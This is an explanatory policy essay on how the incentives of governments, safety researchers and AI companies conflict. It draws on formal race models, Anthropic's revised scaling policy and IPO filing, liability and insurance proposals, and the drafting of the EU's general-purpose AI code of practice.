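# How the incentives of governments, safety researchers and markets conflict in frontier AI

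## What are the three forces, and what is claimed about them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) puts the American firms Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI ahead on almost every measure of general capability in late 2025.

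These models are also a dual-use technology, meaning they have both ordinary civilian uses and military or seriously harmful ones. The two kinds of use often require the same skill. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief break in.

Three groups have much of the influence over how frontier AI develops. Governments want predictable rules and suppliers, and an advantage over rival states. Safety researchers, who study how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it, want independence and broadly agreed norms. Companies and their investors want speed. These aims may conflict, and the strongest version of this view is that no arrangement can satisfy more than two of the three groups at once.

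### What each group wants, and where it splits

Governments want predictability, which means knowing what a supplier and its system will do. They also strongly want an advantage over rival states. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the claim in the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power." These aims conflict because the state writing the rules is also a competitor. A mandatory test before release helps the regulator but slows the state in its competition with a rival.

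Governments face a similar dilemma over how many suppliers they want. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, warns that a near-monopoly at any layer of the industry could make one provider too big to fail, and so give the government less leverage over it. But when there are many providers, officials find it harder to control who gets powerful AI and to coordinate safety practice.

Safety researchers want research independence, which means choosing their own questions, getting access, publishing what they find and warning the public, all without permission from the party they study. They also want norms that most parties accept. Such norms usually come from a multi-stakeholder process, in which companies, researchers, civil society and governments make rules together, and this requires compromise. Independence and agreement can therefore conflict even if no company or ministry objects.

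The deeper split is between researchers who work for a developer and those who don't. A developer's own researchers can examine its model but may need permission to publish, while university researchers can publish freely but may have little to examine. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, offer a way to decide whether a developer's safety researchers belong with the research force or with the company. They separate "hybrid" organisations, where a second set of values guides decisions, from "hijacked" ones, where managers adopt the vocabulary without changing what they do. Their three tests are whether the second set of values lasts, whether it reaches core practices such as evaluation and accountability, and whether the organisation has a working way to settle clashes between the two sets. By those tests, a safety team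 that can delay a launch, and has done so more than once, counts as part of the research force, but one that only writes the ethics page does not. Sarkar and Faik illustrate their method with a hypothetical university tutoring service, so it remains untried on a frontier developer.

Companies want competitive speed, meaning they want to move fast enough that rivals don't take their customers, capital or technical lead. They also want predictability, which for them, unlike for governments, means knowing what the law will require. A firm that has to plan a model well before launch may prefer a strict rule it can read today to a lenient official who might change his mind.

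### One decision: a model that can hack

Suppose a developer finishes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The developer can release the model to everyone, delay the release while defenders fix the software, or restrict access to vetted users.

| | Governments | Safety researchers | Companies and investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Gain: defenders across the economy can find and fix flaws. Lose: criminals and hostile states get the same tool. | Gain: anyone can test the model and publish. Lose: harm may arrive before safeguards do. | Gain: customers and revenue at once. Lose: some protection from blame, lawsuits and sudden official orders. |
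| **Delay** | Gain: time to repair the most important systems. Lose: part of the lead over rival states. | Gain: time for tests. Lose: outsiders have nothing to test and must take the developer's word. | Gain: less risk of a disaster under their name. Lose: customers, to any rival that does not wait. |
| **Restrict** | Gain: knowledge of who holds the tool. Lose: wide defence, since whoever is off the list stays exposed. | Gain: slower spread, and access for those on the list. Lose: independence, because someone else writes the list. | Gain: some revenue and official goodwill. Lose: the mass market. |

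Every option has drawbacks for every group. Members of the same group also disagree about each row. For example, an intelligence agency that hopes to use the flaws itself has reason to favour a short list, while the agency that protects hospitals wants a long one.

Something close to this happened in 2026, according to the writer Sebastian Mallaby in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast recorded that June. He says officials in Washington realised in April that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking ability, could threaten the stability of the internet, and of the financial system above all. They took control of its release ad hoc. For a long time almost nobody had it, then they allowed a wider release, then they reversed themselves and told Anthropic to pull it. OpenAI also had a quite powerful hacking model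 but received no such order.

This is one critic's account, not an official record. If it is roughly right, the government was unpredictable, and the company lost sales and became less able to plan. Mallaby also thinks the benefits of delay are limited. He estimates that Chinese developers are about eight months behind and expects them to publish an equally capable model as open weights, which anyone could download and run without safeguards.

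### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that no single arrangement is best for all three groups, so at some point giving one group more of what it wants means giving another less. The strong claim is that at most two of the three groups can be satisfied at once.

For any feasible arrangement *a*, let G(*a*), R(*a*) and C(*a*) stand for how fully it meets the aims of governments, researchers and companies. The weak claim is that no *a* maximises all three together. The strong claim is that no *a* satisfies G(*a*) ≥ *g*, R(*a*) ≥ *r* and C(*a*) ≥ *c* together, where *g*, *r* and *c* are the thresholds at which each group has enough.

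Most of the argument depends on those thresholds. If each one is set at the highest value its group could ever reach, the strong claim becomes the weak one, that the groups cannot all have everything. If they are set low, almost any truce refutes the strong claim. Anyone who wants to test it therefore has to fix the thresholds before looking at cases. It might be reasonable to say that a government has enough if it knows in advance what its suppliers and their systems will do, and its own rules do not make it fall behind a rival state. Researchers would have enough if they could do the four things that make up independence. A company would have enough if its precautions did not cause it to lose customers, capital or its lead to a competitor that took none.

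Put that way, the company's aim concerns its position relative to its rivals. A delay that binds every competitor equally reduces a developer's revenue but does not change its place in the race, so the behaviour of rivals matters a great deal, and formal race models try to work out how much. A government's wish for advantage is also about relative position, but the consequence is harsher because two rival states cannot both be ahead. This conflict between governments would exist even if researchers and companies agreed on everything, so it is not evidence that the three groups cannot be reconciled.

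The weak claim is hard to refute. One case of agreement would not be enough, because the three groups may happen to agree on a single issue, such as preventing criminals from stealing a model. The evidence would have to cover many disputes and show that developers who admit outside assessors release no later and sell no less, that the assessors publish whatever they find, and that officials give up no control they valued. Few people would expect to find such evidence. But a policymaker also learns very little from the weak claim, since almost any three groups with different jobs have some minor conflicts.

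The strong claim is much easier to refute. A single arrangement that met all three thresholds and survived a serious dispute would disprove it as a general law, though a defender could reply that the technology was too unlike frontier AI. No number of failures can prove the claim, because people may not have tried the right arrangement.

Restricting the release of a hacking model would be a counterexample if independent researchers had access and could publish once repairs were in place, if competitors with similar models faced the same restriction, and if everyone knew the rule beforehand. By Mallaby's account, the Mythos episode failed at least the last two conditions.

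### Where the claim comes from

No single work seems to have made this claim in this form. The claim combines an idea from sociology with one from the study of regulation.

The three-force framing has its roots in the sociological theory of institutional logics, which Roger Friedland and Robert Alford proposed in 1991. As Thornton and Ocasio summarise it in *Institutional logics* (2008), each of society's core institutions has a central logic that limits both the goals people pursue and the means they think acceptable. Friedland and Alford listed the capitalist market, the bureaucratic state, families, democracy and religion. Patricia Thornton added professions and the corporation in 2004. Eliot Freidson had already argued in *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001) that practitioners can control their own work, as an alternative to control by consumers in a market or managers in a bureaucracy.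 His three forms of control resemble the three forces here but don't match them exactly, because his bureaucracy includes corporate managers as well as civil servants.

According to the theory, the disputes persist because each side has a different source of legitimacy. In the scheme that Sarkar and Faik reproduce, a state draws its legitimacy from democratic participation, a market from the share price and a profession from personal expertise. An official, an investor and a scientist can therefore look at the same test result and disagree about who has the right to act on it.

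It offers less support for the strong claim. *The Institutional Logics Perspective* (Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury, 2015) contrasts Friedland and Alford with Max Weber, who thought the contradictions between such spheres were irreconcilable. Friedland and Alford thought the logics were interdependent as well as potentially contradictory, and that people could reconcile them or use one against another. Some of the case studies support their view. In Alberta's health system, a struggle between physicians and a government that wanted business-like care ended with the two sharing power uneasily. American health care moved from domination by the medical profession to a mixture of logics in which none prevails.

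In American higher-education publishing, by contrast, the market logic largely displaced the editors' own. In finance, the professional associations themselves led the move towards the market. Thornton and colleagues, reviewing the field, find that the market logic is spreading and the professions are weakening. Safety researchers could keep their posts and gradually come to judge their work as the company does. That danger is less dramatic than losing a public fight, but perhaps more likely.

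The "at most two" part comes from the policy trilemma, an argument that a policymaker has three goals and must sacrifice at least one. The most developed version here is in Brummer and Yadav (2019), in *Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma*, a study of financial technology. Their three goals are clear rules, market integrity (protection against fraud and instability) and innovation, and they work out the price of each pairing:

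- Regulators who want clear rules and integrity use broad prohibitions, which inhibit innovation.
- Regulators who want clear rules and innovation end up with simple, light rules, which put consumers and markets at risk.
- Regulators who want integrity and innovation need a tangle of rules and exemptions. The cost of compliance goes up, and it falls hardest on small firms and newcomers.

Their example of the first pairing is the New Deal. After the crash of 1929, American legislators required companies that sold securities to disclose information and separated ordinary banking from securities underwriting. The framework remained mostly unchanged for nearly four decades, while new financial ideas faced major obstacles.

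Brummer and Yadav's three goals only partly match the forces in frontier AI. Clear rules correspond to predictability and innovation to speed, but market integrity is a poor stand-in for research independence, because a country could have safe AI and no free researchers, or the reverse. The goals also belong to one regulator, who can weigh them against each other, whereas the claim about frontier AI concerns three groups with separate powers and no common superior. Brummer and Yadav present the claim that a regulator can achieve "at most two" of the goals as a hypothesis, and they illustrate it with three periods of American history chosen for being close to the extremes.

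Writers on AI have since described several trilemmas, and the three goals differ between them. Mallaby and his Council on Foreign Relations colleague Sebastian Elbaum published "The AI Trilemma" in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026. In the June conversation, Mallaby gives the American goals as staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive. His host's introduction treats competition with China as part of innovation and lists preventing a national security catastrophe as a separate goal. Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026) uses the three goals in its title. Because the goals vary this much, dividing the problem into three looks more like a convenient way to arrange it than a discovery about it.

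*A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, by Risse, is the most careful about what "at most two" means. Risse's three requirements are the power to enforce rules, control over the technology and a commitment to human rights. He finds that China falls short on human rights, the United States on enforcement and the European Union on control over the technology. He says all three can go together in principle, and he treats the trilemma as a political condition that is fairly stable but open to change. Mallaby leans the same way. He thinks compulsory federal testing of frontier models before release, modelled on drug approval, would be simple to design and that political will has been missing. Both trilemmas therefore support the strong claim at most as a description of the current situation, not as a law.

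### Two against one

With three groups, a dispute can set two of them against the third in three ways.

- **Governments and companies against researchers.** The state wants an advantage, the company wants speed, and outside scrutiny slows both. Social Europe's phrase for the American relationship is "mutual capture": the state ties its strategy to a handful of firms that answer to shareholders.
- **Governments and researchers against companies.** Officials want to know what a system will do and researchers want access to find out. Compulsory testing before release is the obvious product of this coalition.
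- **Companies and researchers against governments.** Both may want to publish, sell or withhold their work on their own judgement while the state demands secrecy or control. A developer that forbids a military use of its model, with its own safety staff behind it, can produce this line-up.

Each group is divided, so a coalition often includes only part of a group, and its members may have different motives. Researchers might support a licensing rule because it makes models safer, while a large developer might support it because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. Coalitions can also change from one issue to the next within the same year.

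A two-against-one dispute is also not evidence for the strong claim by itself, since the weak claim predicts such disputes too. The claims differ on how the disputes are settled. If the outvoted group gives something up but still meets its threshold, the strong claim has failed in that case. If the outvoted group falls below its threshold every time, whichever group it is, the strong claim starts to look right.

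## Does competition make developers trade safety for speed?

Researchers have built several formal models of how rivals affect a developer's caution. In most of them, competition makes developers less careful, but in one it can make them more careful, largely because the firms that cause accidents also pay for them.

### A race with a single winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The race works like this:

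1. Each team has a capability *c*, meaning how good it is at building AI.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Precautions slow a team down, so one unit of safety cancels one unit of capability.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

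A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

In this model, the danger comes from competition rather than ignorance or recklessness, since every team knows the odds and would lose everything in a disaster.

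Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*). So the follower overtakes when

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

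The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that the follower has no reason to undercut, which is *s* = *D*/*e*, or *s* = 1 if *D*/*e* is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues apply the same formula to the gap between the top two teams in a race with any number of teams.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses *s* = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With a higher *s*, the follower would gain by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.8, for example, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.6 and expect a payoff of almost 0.6, compared with 0.4 for staying behind. At *s* = 0.4, both options give the follower 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

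Now suppose enmity falls to 0.2 and the lead stays at 0.2. Then *D*/*e* = 1, so the leader takes every precaution and there is no risk. The leader is no more capable than before, but it can take more precautions because the follower minds losing less.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners. When *µ* equals *e* and everyone's capabilities are public, their formula gives an average disaster risk of two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five. The risk is higher with more teams because the leader's margin over the second team is usually smaller.

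Most surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that, of the three information settings they compare, the safest is the one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the same example, the two-team risk then falls from two-thirds to a half. Governments and safety researchers both have reasons to want developers' capabilities tested and the results published, but those results also show rivals how close the race is. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

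The model's main weakness is that it assumes a single race. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, and a company that loses one round can win the next, so *e* may be quite low for an ordinary release. It would be much higher if developers believed that some future system would give its owner a permanent lead.

### More firms, more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. The paper finds that when the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival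 is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The three economists also find that if the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race to achieve AGI even though its expected value to them is negative. With fewer firms, each expects to benefit. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

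Competition can lead a firm to race even when every firm would be better off if none did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe win is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −300, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. The expected value of winning is then 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. If the firm withdraws and a rival wins, it gains nothing from a safe outcome but still faces the same risk of catastrophe, so its expected value is −90. The firm therefore prefers to race.

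The pressure to keep up with competitors could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone reduces that pressure.

Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that their effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can afford to spend on safety as well as speed. So a limit on computing power might make a concentrated industry more dangerous. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. That would create the problem CNAS warns about, where a government depends on providers that are too big to fail.

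In the model, a company also has a reason to be careful on its own. If it can convincingly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. A public AI project that put safety first could have a similar effect.

States may face the same incentives as firms. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan starts from the standard finance result that waiting is usually valuable when an investment is very uncertain. Yet the United States and China are speeding up AI investment even though both acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this with a preemption game, in which each side moves early because it fears the other will move first.

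### When competition makes firms more careful

Tsoy (2026) reaches a more optimistic result in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* by looking at a different part of the industry, where one provider supplies a language model to several firms that compete for customers. For example, travel agencies might use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some reputation or pays a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

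In Tsoy's model, a firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/*N*^*β*,

where *N* is the effective amount of safety-training data, *b* measures how expensive the remaining errors are, and *β* measures how quickly errors fall as the data grows. The constant *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model. Safety is therefore a way to cut costs, and a firm with lower costs can take customers from its competitors.

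This makes the competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For two firms with *β* = 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that they aim for about 15% more safety data than the industry optimum if their services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and about 35% more if the services are nearly identical (0.9).

More competition does not always mean more safety, however, because it also reduces each firm's profits and therefore what the firm gains from further investment. When the firms' services are quite different, making the services more similar lowers safety investment. Once they are close substitutes, competition for customers matters more, and further similarity raises investment. With two firms, the turning point is at a similarity of two-thirds.

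Adding firms lowers overall safety in a small market but raises it in a large enough one. Each additional competitor reduces how much safety each firm wants to pay for. But it also gives the provider another customer that benefits from the same safety training, so the provider has more reason to invest.

The provider may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and gets only part of the benefit it creates. The firms would together be willing to pay for a safer model, but they don't end up doing so when each negotiates separately.

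These results do not contradict the race models, because the two rest on almost opposite assumptions. Tsoy assumes that access to the model does not let any firm drive its rivals out of the market, whereas in the race models the winner takes everything. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful. The competitors are firms that use a model, not the frontier developers that build one. The paper is good evidence that markets can reduce bad advice and offensive answers, but it gives little reason to expect that they will prevent a disaster.

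### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic is a useful test case because its founders left OpenAI over safety concerns. If competition changes Anthropic's behaviour, it probably affects less cautious companies too.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework (a developer's published policy on which safeguards it needs at each level of capability). The company promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a hostile essay, describes the original promise as the only line that really bound the company.

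Semafor reported in February 2026, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning seems to be that a developer without such a lead would lose its position by pausing, without stopping the technology's development. This is close to the formula *s* = *D*/*e*, in which a developer's lead limits its level of safety.

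Whether Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is correct depends on who else is in the race. In the earlier example, the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the risk is 60%. If there are only two teams and the leader stops, the follower has nobody left to beat and can take every precaution. But if there is also a third team, 0.1 behind the second, the remaining two race each other when the leader stops. The new leader then chooses *s* = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. Frontier AI has several strong developers, so the argument is a serious one.

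The argument is weaker against slowing down than against stopping. A developer that stops leaves its rivals to compete with each other, but one that continues carefully can still influence them. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down too if they believe the developer's commitment to do so. A policy that a company can rewrite whenever it likes is not very believable, and the same was true of the original pledge.

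Competition may not have caused the rewrite, since Anthropic might have changed its mind about whether pauses work even if its rivals had been weaker. But the race models would predict a condition that depends on the company's lead, and such a condition is hard to explain without competition.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks to potential investors. It filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a total of more than $107 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

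Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, one of several delays in the industry that year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). Demand was growing extremely fast at the time, and revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times the figure a year earlier. So competition does not remove every precaution. However, security can also be in a company's commercial interest, since a developer whose model is stolen or misused may lose customers.

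On development speed, the filing fits the race models better. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the full document, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not take up pacing by itself. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz also concludes that the company will accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with employee-like access, but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for a slowdown before the filing.

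The other conclusion concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Mowshowitz reads this as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. If he is right, Anthropic has a high *e* in the race model, because it thinks it cannot safely leave to competitors the kind of development that pacing is meant to slow.

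Anthropic's spending plans also make delay expensive. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) takes these figures from the amended filing of 2 November:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result, second quarter | $974 million profit |
| Operating result, third quarter | $567 million loss |
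| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.8 billion |
| Committed purchases and leases, nearly all for computing | $895.4 billion |
| Part of those commitments due within 12 months | $69.8 billion |

A full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the next twelve months. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a delay, but its total commitments are almost seven times its cash, and it can't easily meet them unless revenue keeps growing. Booking that much computing power in advance gives a company a strong reason to keep releasing models that people will pay for.

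Pressure from shareholders is probably less important. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force the company to go faster by voting. They can sell their shares, though, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in stock.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic devoted more than 90 pages to risk factors and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The shares still ended their first day 17% above the offer price. A warning in a prospectus is partly legal protection, and investors may not have believed it. But Dziuda's explanation of why firms keep racing also applies to shareholders. Even an investor who believed the warning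 had little reason to stay away, because a catastrophe on that scale would destroy the value of whatever else they bought.

Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to look like a normal business. If he is right, the stock market gives even a safety-minded developer a reason to talk less about the risks that most concern its researchers.

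### When customers can make developers careful

One argument against the race models is that unreliable products lose customers. A business that uses AI for its accounts or customer service loses money when the AI makes mistakes, so it has a good reason to choose a dependable model. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI in June, largely because it had focused early on business customers. The Indian Express reported that by September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months. A developer with a reputation for safety could therefore also be the one that grows fastest.

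These figures show that businesses buy a lot from Anthropic, but not why. Businesses may care less about reliability than raw ability. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to its models being weaker than its rivals'. People disliked several Claude versions, and OpenAI had an impressive competitor. Customers who switch that quickly can punish a careless developer, but they can just as easily punish one that delays a better model for safety reasons.

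Customer pressure works best when failures are frequent enough to notice, when they harm the customer, and when switching is easy. It works badly when somebody else is harmed. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have been a customer of the company that built the model. Customers also can't learn from experience about a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

### What liability and insurance can do

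Liability is meant to deal with harm to outsiders. If courts make a developer pay for the damage it causes, the developer has a financial reason to prevent it. In Tsoy's model, larger fines for accidents raise safety investment, but they also cut profits and might slow AI adoption.

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent damage greater than it can pay for, a problem that lawyers call judgment-proofness. For example, a developer with $100 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage creates an expected harm of $10 billion. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that eliminated the risk, even though the precaution would be worth $10 billion to society.

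Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers could correct some of this. People take less care when someone else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. But insurers also want to avoid paying, so they can fund safety research, charge risky clients more, inspect them, require certain safeguards or refuse to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

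Trout expects insurance to add little for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, because customers and courts already give companies reasons to be careful. Insurance could add most for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customer pressure could therefore reduce everyday errors while insurers deal with rare disasters.

Trout doubts that the market will produce catastrophe insurance for AI developers without help, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophic risks. Critics of the idea also point out that insurers competing for business have sometimes set prices too low, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. In response, Trout would legally require the major developers to buy catastrophe cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive,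 an insurer that it owns itself. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the idea, though he says the company did not fund the research.

Insurers would find it hard to price an unprecedented catastrophe, although Trout looks at nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks as cases where they have had to try. Any insurer can also pay only a limited amount, so the largest losses would fall on the state or the victims, and no payment could make up for human extinction.

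Insurance could still help before a disaster, because a company has to pay the premium in advance. Armstrong and colleagues do not include insurance, but it is easy to add to their two-team example. Suppose the winner must pay a premium of *t*(1 − *s*) before launch, so that a riskier system costs more to insure. If the follower cuts corners to overtake, it now has to pay for the extra risk. The safest level that the leader can choose without being undercut becomes

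*s* = (*D* + *t*(1 + *D*))/(*e* + *t*).

With a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and *t* = 0.25, the leader chooses *s* = 0.67 instead of 0.4. The risk of disaster falls from 60% to about 33%.

This works only if the insurer can measure how safe a system is and the follower has to buy insurance too. If only the leader has to buy it, the follower can still overtake at the same cost as before, and the leader has to keep *s* at 0.4. An American insurance requirement would therefore do little to slow the race if the closest rival were a Chinese developer that did not have to buy insurance.

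## How predictable are the rules for frontier AI, and who makes them?

A rule can ease the pressure to race only if it binds every serious competitor and each can tell what it requires. As of December 2026, the European Union comes closest to having such a rule. The United States has some state laws, an unfinished bill in Congress and a voluntary accord between the president and six companies.

Companies' desire for predictable rules can also conflict with governments' desire to foresee dangers. A fixed list of tests helps a company plan, but it won't warn officials about a danger nobody had thought of when the list was written. Officials would learn more if they could demand any test at any time, but that would make it harder for the company to plan.

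Timing makes the choice harder. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

European legislators had been working on the AI Act for more than a year when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they had designed it around particular uses such as hiring and credit scoring. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that they added general-purpose AI only late in the process, which left the provisions on it rather vague. They responded by putting broad duties in the law, which they adopted in 2024, and leaving the details to a code of practice that experts could write later.

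### Writing the European code

The Act requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Suppliers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The code explains how to meet these duties, which apply whether or not a developer signs it.

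The AI Office, the European Commission unit that runs this part of the law, invited almost anyone with a stake to take part. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included developers, businesses that build on their models, copyright holders, campaign groups and academics. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, put the number at nearly 1,400 for the first round. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text. Participants could comment in four working groups, or in writing within two weeks. Developers could also attend separate workshops with the experts in charge.

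Those workshops became the main grievance. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, insiders say that about 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops and never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. At the larger meetings, these organisations had to submit questions beforehand and could react to other speakers only with emojis. They got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and heard there that only minor changes were still possible. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. Both complaints can be true, since the developers, though outnumbered, had more time with the people writing the text.

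The drafts moved closer to what the companies wanted on discrimination and copyright. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be removed from the list of risks that developers of advanced models must assess, and the third draft made assessing it optional. CDT, a civil liberties group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act itself gives discrimination as an example of such a risk. The final core list, as set out in Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions.

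On copyright, early drafts of the code would have required developers to check the legal status of training data obtained from others. The third draft called only for reasonable efforts to get information about that data, and Inside Global Tech's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the final code dropped this requirement too.

Safety researchers who worry about catastrophes got much of what they wanted from the talks, while groups that worry about rights did not, though both are easily lumped together as "civil society". Companies resisted independent outside evaluation of advanced models, and there was talk of removing it, but the final code made it mandatory, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The code allows exceptions, for instance when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. One participant told Corporate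 Europe Observatory that the industry fought outside evaluation far less hard than it fought the copyright rules, which may explain why the requirement survived.

Companies' freedom also came with some loss of clarity. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, found that the final text gave less detail on how a developer should assess systemic risk and relied more on general principles. The European Commission was still clarifying the code more than fifteen months later. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret one commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk.

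### Who signed, and why it mattered

The companies' best bargaining tool was the threat not to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some officials had begun to measure the code's success by the number of big American signatories, so a company could offer its signature in return for a weaker text. They also complain that a few American companies got exclusive access to the latest version near the end of the process. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission and knew it well, but this was an opinion piece written during the dispute. Euronews (2025) reported that the American government's mission to the EU had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

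By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta said in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign the code, and it never did. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

In return, signatories get predictability. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* commits officials to judging signatories mainly on whether they follow the code. A company that does not sign has to show that its own methods satisfy the law, which takes more work and leaves more room for dispute.

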